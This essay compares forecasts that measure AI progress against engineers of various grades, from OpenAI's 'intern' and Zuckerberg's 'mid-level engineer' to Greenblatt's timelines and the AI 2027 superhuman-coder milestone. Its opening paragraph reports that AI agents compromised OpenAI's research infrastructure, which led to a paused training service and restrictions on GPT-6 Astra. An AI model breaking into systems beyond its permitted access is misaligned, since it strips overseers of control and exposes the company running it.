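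OpenAI could also miss the date by choice. On July 20, 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a training service, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7 it further restricted GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. The restrictions mostly moved research to weaker models, which may slow work on an automated researcher more than the drop in total computing power suggests. Anyone forecasting the 2028 goal should therefore decide beforehand whether a system that OpenAI could have built, but held back for safety, counts as meeting it.

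### Mid-level, mid-career and staff-level engineers

Other uses of job titles are much looser. On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that could "effectively" be a mid-level engineer that year. Unlike most such remarks, the forecast has a date, but the word "effectively" leaves it unclear what the AI would have to do to qualify.

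On a strict reading of the forecast, Meta or a competitor should have been able to hand whole features to an AI by the end of 2025 and get acceptable results about as often as from its mid-level staff. Nobody in Anthropic's staff survey that November thought Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate even a junior researcher, which suggests that this did not happen. The jobs differ, and Anthropic's junior staff are highly selected, but it would be surprising if a model that could not do an entry-level job there could do a mid-level one elsewhere.

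On a loose reading, Zuckerberg only meant that AI would write code as well as a mid-level engineer. That was arguably true by November, when Opus 4.5 tied with Anthropic's best applicant on a two-hour coding test. Anyone scoring the forecast would have to choose between the two readings after the event, and that choice would decide the result.

OpenAI uses a job title in another way in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable "mid-career research engineer" as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The threshold is based on how much the model helps researchers, so the model doesn't have to be able to do the engineer's job. For example, if such an assistant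 would save a researcher ten hours a week, an AI that saved one hour on each of ten small tasks would have the same impact, even if it couldn't replace any of OpenAI's engineers.

The fixed comparison with 2024 is useful because it keeps the standard from rising as researchers get used to better tools. But to apply the threshold literally, OpenAI would need to know how much more its researchers would have done in 2024 with such a human assistant. The company could estimate this by giving some researchers an extra engineer and comparing them with colleagues who had only the AI, although the engineers would by now be used to working with AI too.

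The highest title, staff engineer, came with a product launch. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* takes its headline from a tester's remark about Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The remark describes how the work felt, so it can't be false in the way a forecast can. A tester can find that a model discusses a design as well as a staff engineer does without having to rely on it for the rest of the job.

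An employer could test the stronger claim by letting Fable 5.2 make technical decisions for several teams, as staff engineers do, and counting how many of those decisions had to be reversed within six months. At launch, Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers. That is compatible with the model replacing some of them, but it would be surprising if staff engineers were the first.

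OpenAI chose "intern" in September to describe how much direction its agents needed, while the tester who used "staff-level" in November was probably impressed by Fable 5.2's technical ability. A model can easily rank high on one and low on the other. In October, Epoch also gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2's immediate predecessor the same average score on work that its own staff do. The change in titles therefore does not mean that AI climbed four grades in two months.

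## Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts about junior and median engineers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who criticized Anthropic's rule for its staff surveys, has also made forecasts that compare AI with engineers. He soon corrected the job title he had used in one of them.

In early 2025, Greenblatt commented on a post by Steve Newman about how soon AGI might arrive. He asked Newman to imagine an AI that could do most of a research engineer's job at a company such as OpenAI. With it, the company's researchers would get as much done as they would without advanced AI if they all worked ten times as fast. Greenblatt thought there was about a 20% chance that an AI company would get there by January 2027, or 25% with some extra time for staff to adopt the tools.

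### From a junior hire to a median one

Newman thought a tenfold speedup would take something close to AGI, because AI would have to automate at least 90% of what the researchers do. If the automated work takes no time and the rest takes as long as before, the speedup is:

1 / (1 − 0.90) = 10

Automating 80% of the work would speed it up only fivefold. Newman expected the last part of the 90% to include tasks that depend on taste and unwritten knowledge.

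Greenblatt replied that researchers can change what they work on. Suppose they divide their time equally between two lines of research that are about equally useful, and AI makes the first go 30 times as fast but doesn't help with the second. If they all move to the first, they could speed up more than tenfold even if the best ideas there start to run out. He also thought AI might achieve a tenfold speedup by doing fairly ordinary work, such as writing software and debugging experiments, extremely fast and cheaply. As an example, he described junior hires who were nearly free, worked at all hours and ten times as fast as people, and could be copied as many times as the company wanted.

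Newman, a software engineer for 35 years, doubted that anyone could manage such a workforce. Junior programmers had often been very helpful to him, but managing them sometimes took more work than doing the job himself, because they didn't understand the situation well enough to make good choices. He didn't think he had ever led a team more than about five times as productive as he was alone, even when many of its members were senior.

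Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that AI companies have vast amounts of money. If a shortage of competent engineers were holding back their research, the companies would already have hired more.

Greenblatt then withdrew the word "junior" because it can imply weaker programming skills, and he had mainly meant that the AI would know little about the company. He told Ruthenis to think instead of the median engineering hire at an AI company, or someone slightly better.

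This is a much higher standard. At the hypothetical company that hires the top 5% of its applicants by test score, the median hire outscores 97.5% of applicants. But the correction only partly addresses Newman's complaint, which was more about context than skill. Greenblatt thought a company could train an AI on its own code and infrastructure. The remaining context for a week's work might then fit into a million tokens, about as much text as six or seven books.

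"Median hire" also specifies a percentile, the 50th among the engineers AI companies hire. Anthropic's question about an L4, OpenAI's "intern" and Zuckerberg's "mid-level engineer" each refer to a grade, but none specifies whether the AI must match a strong, typical or weak engineer in that grade. Outsiders would still struggle to check Greenblatt's version, because they can't see how well the companies' hires perform.

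### Compute and senior judgment

Ruthenis's main objection was that faster engineers would not help much, because chips and senior judgment limit AI research. AI companies presumably keep all their chips busy, so ten times the engineering labor would not let them run ten times as many experiments. The AI engineers would also use some of those chips themselves. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a company that chooses the wrong method can waste millions of dollars on a training run. Ruthenis thought only senior researchers had the research taste to choose well, and they can only think so fast.

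Greenblatt answered that his forecast was about how much more the staff would get done, not how much faster AI would improve. A shortage of chips could therefore slow AI progress without making his forecast wrong. He also thought most of the labor in AI research was engineering. People with relevant experience had told him that many researchers have decent taste and that fast execution matters at least as much as taste. Faster engineers could also ease the shortage of chips by making experiments more efficient.

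Ruthenis accepted that this was a different claim from the one he had attacked, but still expected a speedup of perhaps 2x, not 10x.

To show that the AI workers would be affordable, Greenblatt estimated the cost of running 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. He assumed that each copy produced 70 tokens per second, spent three-quarters of its time waiting for experiments, and cost $15 per million tokens:

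50 × 70 × 0.25 × 31,536,000 seconds × $15 / 1,000,000 = $414,000

Greenblatt rounded this cost to $400,000 a year, comparable to the salary of one employee at an AI company. The estimate leaves out the cost of processing the text that the models read. Sonnet was not good enough to do the work, and he expected that the first model that could do it would cost much more to run, but that the price would soon fall.

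Another commenter calculated what would happen if researchers spent half their time writing code and half waiting for training runs. Making them write code ten times as fast would speed them up by:

1 / (0.50 + 0.50 / 10) = 1.8

Greenblatt agreed with the arithmetic, but expected people who could code that fast to reorganize their work so that they waited less.

The evidence from Anthropic in October 2026 falls between the two positions. METR's figures imply that AI alone had raised the company's pace of progress to about 1.7x. Redwood has a formula for how staff speed affects progress. Using its best guess for the value of extra labor, researchers would have to work about 3.8 times as fast to reach that pace, and using the lowest value Redwood finds plausible, 11 times as fast. Anthropic has therefore probably passed the 2x that Ruthenis was willing to accept but probably not reached Greenblatt's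 10x, even though its staff informally report 12x. According to Mowshowitz, METR also found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic removed much of the evidence.

### How steady progress can look like a sudden jump

Ruthenis also thought that language models had made almost no progress for years on a group of skills that included innovation, reliability and solving unfamiliar problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that models could be improving steadily at these skills without anyone noticing. He asked Ruthenis to suppose that GPT-2 was four standard deviations worse than the average person, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two, and o1, then a recent OpenAI model, one.

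If people's abilities follow a normal curve, these distances correspond to the following ranks:

| Model | Standard deviations below the average person | Percentile of people | People it outscores, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 0.003 | 3 |
| GPT-3 | 3 | 0.13 | 135 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 2.3 | 2,275 |
| o1 | 1 | 16 | 15,866 |
| Next model | 0 | 50 | 50,000 |

Each model improves on the last by the same amount, but the share of people it outscores rises by 0.13 percentage points, then 2, then 14, then 34. If an evaluator compared each model with 20 randomly chosen people, the first three models would most likely outscore nobody, o1 would outscore about three people, and the next model about ten. Someone who saw only those results would conclude that progress had begun with o1.

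The jump is even sharper in a narrower group. Suppose that engineers at AI companies average two standard deviations above the general population, and that their abilities vary half as much. The model that matches the average person would be at the 0.003rd percentile of these engineers. If progress continued at the same rate, the next three models would be at the 2nd, 50th and 98th percentiles. A company that waited until AI could match its weakest hires would have about one model generation to prepare before AI matched its median hire.

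Kokotajlo made up his numbers, and they don't prove that models were improving at these skills. If models had made no progress, the ranks would also have stayed near zero. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster needs a test on which weak models can score above zero. Kokotajlo pointed to models' quick improvement on METR's tasks, which require some independent work. Ruthenis suspected that such benchmarks were not measuring the skills that mattered.

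### A timeline for Anthropic's prediction

Greenblatt became more skeptical of very early automation during 2025. In August, he estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. This was fast, but the much bigger jump he had thought plausible, to a horizon of about eight hours by August, had not happened.

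In November 2025, Greenblatt challenged an official Anthropic prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Anthropic had told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt thought this included the ability to carry on AI research with practically no human help. He gave such AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

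Anthropic had published few predictions for the months in between, so Greenblatt worked out what someone who shared its view should expect. He started with the month-by-month AI 2027 scenario and compressed 27 months of its progress into 17. The result was not his own forecast. He wanted people to notice early if Anthropic's prediction was going wrong.

| Due | Speed of research engineers | What AI can do | Result by early December 2026 |
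|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | Half of tasks that take 1.5 hours | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Most one-day tasks | Roughly on time |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Most two-week tasks | Missed on task length |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Most tasks of many months; functionally, a junior research engineer's job | Missed, except perhaps the speedup |
| December 2026 | Not applicable | All or nearly all research engineering | Almost certainly a miss |
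| February 2027 | Not applicable | All or nearly all AI research and development | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Not applicable | "Powerful AI" | Not yet due |

The task lengths are for an engineer at the company who has the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. This is roughly the median hire in Greenblatt's corrected comparison. He used "functionally" automating the junior job to mean that AI could do the job with a bit of management. It would be much faster than most human employees but would need help in a few places where they wouldn't, so it would not be a full drop-in replacement.

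Greenblatt halved METR's horizons to compare them with the timeline, because he guessed that AI would do worse on randomly chosen tasks inside an AI company than on METR's tidier ones. On METR's trend, the horizon would reach 16 hours at the end of 2026, which would be eight hours, or one workday, inside a company. He therefore expected December 2026 to look roughly like March in the timeline, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast.

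His main argument for the 6% was that the timeline required AI to improve far faster than the trend. Between March and June 2026, the length of tasks AI could do had to grow from one workday to ten, doubling about every four weeks. In the comments on the forum version of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he said he expected a doubling time of about five and a half months. He also thought that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, AI progress might speed up by only about 70%. And beating decent engineers would not be enough to automate the whole job, since AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at something to beating all of them.

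One reader checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a pattern will continue from how long it has lasted. METR's trend had held for six years, so the rule gives it a 7/8 chance of holding in each further year. If half of all breaks are upward, the chance of an upward break within two years is:

(1 − (7/8)^2) / 2 = 0.12

The reader got 11% and considered 6% plausible for a break as large as Anthropic's prediction needed. But the rule doesn't account for the size of a break, and a modest acceleration would not have produced powerful AI by early 2027. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the chance was below 12% than that it was near 6%.

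### The timeline against the record

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a METR horizon of about 12 hours, though this measurement was very uncertain. Halving that gives about six hours of company work, slightly less than the workday forecast for March. After Anthropic released the system card for Mythos Preview in April, Redwood guessed that AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.75 times as fast at research engineering. Greenblatt had expected that speedup at the end of the year, so his forecast was about eight months too late on this measure.

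METR's tasks were too short to test the timeline's forecast for June when it came due. In November, METR used longer tasks and estimated the time horizon of the best models at about a work week. Halving this to get the horizon inside a company gives 20 hours, a quarter of the June forecast. In the timeline, AI would also succeed by itself at the vast majority of tasks that take a day or two, but OpenAI's staff often had to step in even on successful tasks of a day or less.

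AI reached those 20 hours about 13 months after the timeline's starting point. In the timeline, it passed 20 hours in April, after about six and a half months, so real progress was roughly half as fast as in the timeline. Greenblatt had expected it to be a third or a quarter as fast. Another reader of his November post had argued that horizons were doubling every 3.45 months and would reach about three days by December 2026. That forecast was closer to METR's result than Greenblatt's forecast of 16 hours.

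The September forecast about a junior research engineer did not come true, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The AI research intern that OpenAI announced that month still worked under human direction. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 was well below the company's own staff. The model also fell short of Epoch's employee standard in October.

However, the fivefold speedup expected in September may have arrived. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, the 1.7x pace at Anthropic in October would require engineers to work about ten times as fast. He had thought this only 15% likely by the end of 2026. Redwood's formula gives a lower figure, 3.8x, but it covers all research staff, including people whose work AI helps with less.

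Both conversions are rough, but engineers at Anthropic seem to have got something like the fivefold speedup in Greenblatt's timeline from AI that could not do the junior engineer's job described there. In the timeline, AI took over that job at the same time as engineers reached that speedup.

The December line requires AI to do practically all research engineering. In November, Anthropic still did not think its newest model was close to replacing all its researchers and engineers.

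### Greenblatt's revision in April 2026

The timeline was too slow in one area. It had AI completing enormous software projects from scratch, such as rewriting a major compiler in another language, in about October or November 2026. AI could already do a lot of this kind of work by spring 2026, which was one of the main reasons Greenblatt revised his forecasts in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering).

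Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He gave 30% to a slightly easier milestone, at which an AI company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% to full automation, at which firing them all would slow research by only about 5%. His median date for the easier milestone was early 2031. He called these guesses unstable and had changed them moderately in the week before publishing them.

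Neither milestone is defined by comparison with a junior or median engineer. A company could reach the easier one with AI that was worse than its median hire at some parts of the job, if the AI was valuable enough at the rest.

Greenblatt had expected AI to have a time horizon about four times as long as METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He later revised the ratio to about 20, and possibly well over 100. He estimated that models that were public at the start of March had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks, and a much shorter 90% horizon.

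The reason is that an AI can write its own tests for these tasks and keep improving its program until it passes them. If the AI makes a bad decision, a test will often reveal the problem, and the AI can try again. This doesn't work nearly as well when only a large training run could show whether an idea is good. Greenblatt thought that most AI research at companies needs either expensive checks of this kind or a fair amount of judgment.

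The results of Greenblatt's own trials varied widely by task. He gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each, along with instructions that took him an hour or two to write. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low. He also asked them to improve an AI research result that was already well optimized. On that task, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

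These results support both sides of the 2025 discussion. AI had become a very productive engineer on large projects sooner than Greenblatt expected, but it still had the weakness in research taste that Ruthenis had emphasized. Greenblatt thought that AI's taste and judgment were improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work independently, and that at the current rate it would take at least several years to match the research taste of top experts.

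He made this forecast seven months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the assessment led many people to reconsider their timelines. One of them, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz notes that many skeptics remain.

Greenblatt also returned to the kind of worker he had described in 2025, but without giving a job title. He believed that much of AI progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a lot. AI might resemble such engineers if its taste improved moderately. People would still have to supply ideas and some of the judgment, but the AI could do months of work on a project by itself.

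## The AI 2027 authors' forecasts: the best engineer and the median researcher

Greenblatt's very fast engineers with mediocre taste closely resemble the superhuman coder, the first big milestone in AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the milestone in detail and tries to predict when it will arrive.

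### Quality, speed, number and cost

A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every research engineer on staff, using 5% of the company's compute. On average, each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

Take an invented company with 200 research engineers and 500,000 chips:

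30 × 200 = 6,000 agents

6,000 × 30 = 180,000 best engineers' worth of coding

0.05 × 500,000 / 6,000 = about 4 chips per agent

The company would have the coding labor of 900 copies of its best engineer for every engineer on its staff.

Milestones based on a junior hire usually specify only the quality of the work. An AI that matched an entry-level engineer but cost ten times as much to run would meet such a milestone, though hardly anyone would use it. The superhuman coder milestone also covers speed and cost, so an AI that equaled the best engineer at human speed and cost would not yet meet it. In one of the AI 2027 calculations, Lifland guessed that going from such an AI to a superhuman coder would take 6.9 months, with an 80% range of 1 to 48 months.

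"Best engineer" is also less vague than "junior", although the standard is higher at larger companies. If engineers' abilities follow a normal curve, the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The AI must also handle coding in every researcher's specialty, which probably no single engineer can do, but it doesn't have to choose which experiments to run.

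But the superhuman coder milestone is very hard to observe. An evaluator would need to know how much compute the company has, how well thousands of agents work at once, and how long the company's best engineer takes on the same tasks. The company is unlikely to spare that engineer for months of timed tests. It is easier to test an AI against a junior engineer, because the evaluator can give it a junior engineer's assignments and see whether the results are acceptable.

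### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic's first method extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The best model in March 2025 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and they assumed horizons were doubling about every 4.5 months.

Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland's estimate for real coding projects timed with the best people was only six months, but METR's tasks are tidier and the people it times are slower, so the same ability should correspond to a longer horizon on METR's scale.

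Both forecasters also gave a substantial probability (45% for Lifland, 40% for Jurkovic) to growth that speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that someone who can manage a one-month project may need to learn little more to manage a two-month one. Their medians imply these waiting times from March 2025:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | If doublings take 4.5 months each | If each doubling is 10% quicker |
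|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10.0 | 45 months, to December 2028 | 29 months, to August 2027 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months, to April 2031 | 37 months, to April 2028 |

In the last column, an 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon changes the date by only eight months. If each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, even an infinite number of them takes a limited time:

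4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon would then become infinite by December 2028, so an AI would meet any requirement by then. Nearly half of Lifland's forecast therefore depended on an assumption that METR's data could not yet confirm.

The full simulation also added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the public does, and accounted for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

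### Listing the gaps between a benchmark and the job

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had timed people for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated that AI would reach a score of 1.5 on five of the seven tasks around 2026. That score beats about 95% of human attempts, but they thought the best person would average roughly that, since some attempts do well by luck.

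They then listed, as a series of steps, what such an AI would still lack. Each step keeps all the earlier requirements and adds one. They estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 rate of progress, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch did the same.

| What the AI must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
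| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirtyfold speed, and 30 agents per engineer | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

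FutureSearch allowed 18 months for AI to learn to work without supplied tests, six times as long as Jurkovic. Evidence from 2026 suggests that Jurkovic's figure was too low. AI could complete enormous projects when tests would catch its mistakes, but Anthropic's staff found that Claude still struggled with a week's worth of ambiguous work.

Jurkovic allowed 12 days for the skills specific to a leading AI company, because training a model for a specific use is usually quick. That may be enough for technical knowledge, but a company's priorities change from week to week, and staff also named those as a weakness.

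### The medians of April and May 2025

Each entry gives the median year for a superhuman coder, with the 80% range in brackets.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | None |
| Time horizon, May | 2029 (2026–2052) | None | None |
| Benchmark and gaps, April | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
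| Benchmark and gaps, May | 2030 (2026–2095) | None | None |
| Overall judgment, April | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

None of the overall medians was 2027, but 2027 was one of the most likely single years in every model-based forecast. The medians are later than the most likely years because the ranges extend much further after those years than before them. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

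Lifland's two model medians each moved by two years between April and May, after readers criticized the model. In December, the authors reported a bug in how the code handled research speedups. If research went 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug shifted the median by about nine months. Changes this large without much new evidence about AI are a good reason to take the wide ranges more seriously than the medians.

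### An AI with median research taste

Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have research taste at least as good as the median researcher's at leading AI companies, although the definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require it. The AI would be better than the best engineer at coding but might only match a typical researcher at choosing experiments.

A percentile of taste doesn't show how much better experiments would get. The authors' later model therefore includes a "median to top taste multiplier", roughly how many times as much progress a top researcher gets from the same experiments budget as a median one. Lifland and Kokotajlo both now use a median estimate of 4. Suppose that "top" means the best in 1,000 and that taste follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale:

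| Percentile of researchers | Progress from the same budget, relative to the median researcher |
|---|---|
| 16th | 0.64x |
| 50th | 1x |
| 84th | 1.57x |
| 98th | 2.45x |
| 99.9th | 4x |

Going from the 98th to the 99.9th percentile multiplies progress by 1.63, slightly more than going from the 50th to the 84th.

Redwood's formula, in which experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45, gives some idea of what this is worth to a company if better taste acts like extra compute. If the people who now choose a company's experiments are twice as good as the median researcher, handing their choices to a median AI would halve the value of the compute, while a top AI would double it. With the same amount of labor, the pace would change by these factors:

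0.5^0.45 = 0.73

2^0.45 = 1.37

A company whose AI had median taste would therefore keep its best researchers in charge of experiments. The fictional company would have the coding capacity of 180,000 engineers, but the few hundred people deciding what to try would limit how much of it the company could use. It could use the AI's spare labor to analyze past experiments more carefully.

How long this would last depends on how quickly the AI's taste improves. In replies to readers of the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland calls this rate by far the most important parameter for the speed of progress after AI has automated coding. Kokotajlo expected taste to improve faster than Lifland did. When Lifland's value was put into Kokotajlo's version of the model, the time between automated coding and superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.

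### The automated coder

The authors' newer model replaces the superhuman coder with a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The new milestone drops the requirements for 30 times as many coders and 30 times the speed. Like Greenblatt's easier milestone, it also allows the AI to be worse than people at some tasks.

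AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Lifland's figure was 125 years, partly because Lifland thought the AI would have to be more reliable and take over longer tasks.

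Readers had trouble with the definition. One pointed out that no company actually has to choose between firing its engineers and giving up AI, and that either choice would probably ruin it. The reader also couldn't tell which point met the definition in the wide range between a company that would collapse without its engineers and one that has already let them go because they added too little. One of the authors acknowledged these weaknesses but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

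Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with its engineers' pay. That would be easy to measure but could mislead, because a company may spend heavily on AI that makes its engineers more productive, which is a reason to keep them. In August, OpenAI's median researcher was using AI at a rate of about $150,000 a year, and the heaviest-using tenth of researchers at more than $1.7 million, at customer prices and assuming 250 workdays a year. The higher figure is probably well above most of those researchers' salaries, yet OpenAI's agents still needed significant steering.

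Because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to forecast it in August. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates uplift in coding. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1x means no benefit. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the excess over 1x was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x:

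log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months

That points to about May 2028. If the milestone needed 32x instead, it would arrive only about four months later, so this method depends much less on guessing the milestone's threshold. It depends more on the current uplift, which companies mostly estimate by asking their staff.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they could have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

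They also compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The latest update, on November 10, moved the forecasts much further. Lifland and his colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this milestone a 50% chance before 2029.

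The main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. The AI 2027 authors calculated from it that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7x, five months ahead of the scenario. But a total acceleration of only 1.3x would not have surprised METR, and if AI was responsible for 80% of that increase, it had raised the pace to just 1.24x. A superhuman researcher also needs excellent taste, which METR's measurements on well-specified tasks hardly cover.

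### Tests of research taste

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can tell good research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The AI had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

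The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Someone flipping a coin would do as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested many models, so the best score could be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure is also questionable, because the researchers' estimated agreement before the discussions and the filtering was only 53%, barely better than chance. If experts disagree this much about which proposals are good, nobody can confidently say which researcher is at the 50th percentile of taste. A LessWrong reader also objected that, in *TASTE*, people seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web.

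*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested another part of taste and got a very different result. One AI receives a research problem, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI writes all the code. *TasteVal* measures the first AI's taste by how much less compute it needs than an expert to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37).

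With 24 experts on eight tasks, the baseline was typically the best of about three people. That person would on average be at the 75th percentile of such experts. Using the spread in the table above, Opus 5.5 would be at about the 99th percentile, or the 84th at the low end of the interval. This conversion is rough because the experts may differ from researchers at leading AI companies. Each task also came with a chosen problem and a score, and AI does best under those conditions.

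The two tests are compatible if AI is good at designing experiments but poor at judging which problems matter. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) provides some support from political science. It found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *IdeaTaste*, which compared research that models proposed using only literature available in 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. However, this comparison measures how well AI predicts what researchers will do, so an AI with better taste than the researchers would also score badly.

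### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics without being able to ask profound questions or found new fields. Mathematicians value new concepts for their own sake, but AI companies mainly want methods that work. Patel thinks the companies can find many such methods by trying a huge number of ideas and combining work from neighboring fields. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

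If this is right, AI with median taste could speed up research a great deal. But wrong ideas are easier to discard in mathematics than in training large models, where testing one can take a lot of compute. With a taste multiplier of 4, an AI with median taste would need four times the experiment budget to match a top researcher. TasteVal's results support Patel's case here, since Opus 5.5 used less compute than the experts.

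Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI researchers could keep getting far more out of a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. Each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that.

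Patel and Erdil are partly forecasting different things. Patel's nearest date is for AI matching the best people in one profession, who work almost entirely on computers, while Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation. Even if AI matched the best AI researchers by 2028, shortages of chips and data could keep it from taking over everyone else's work until 2040.
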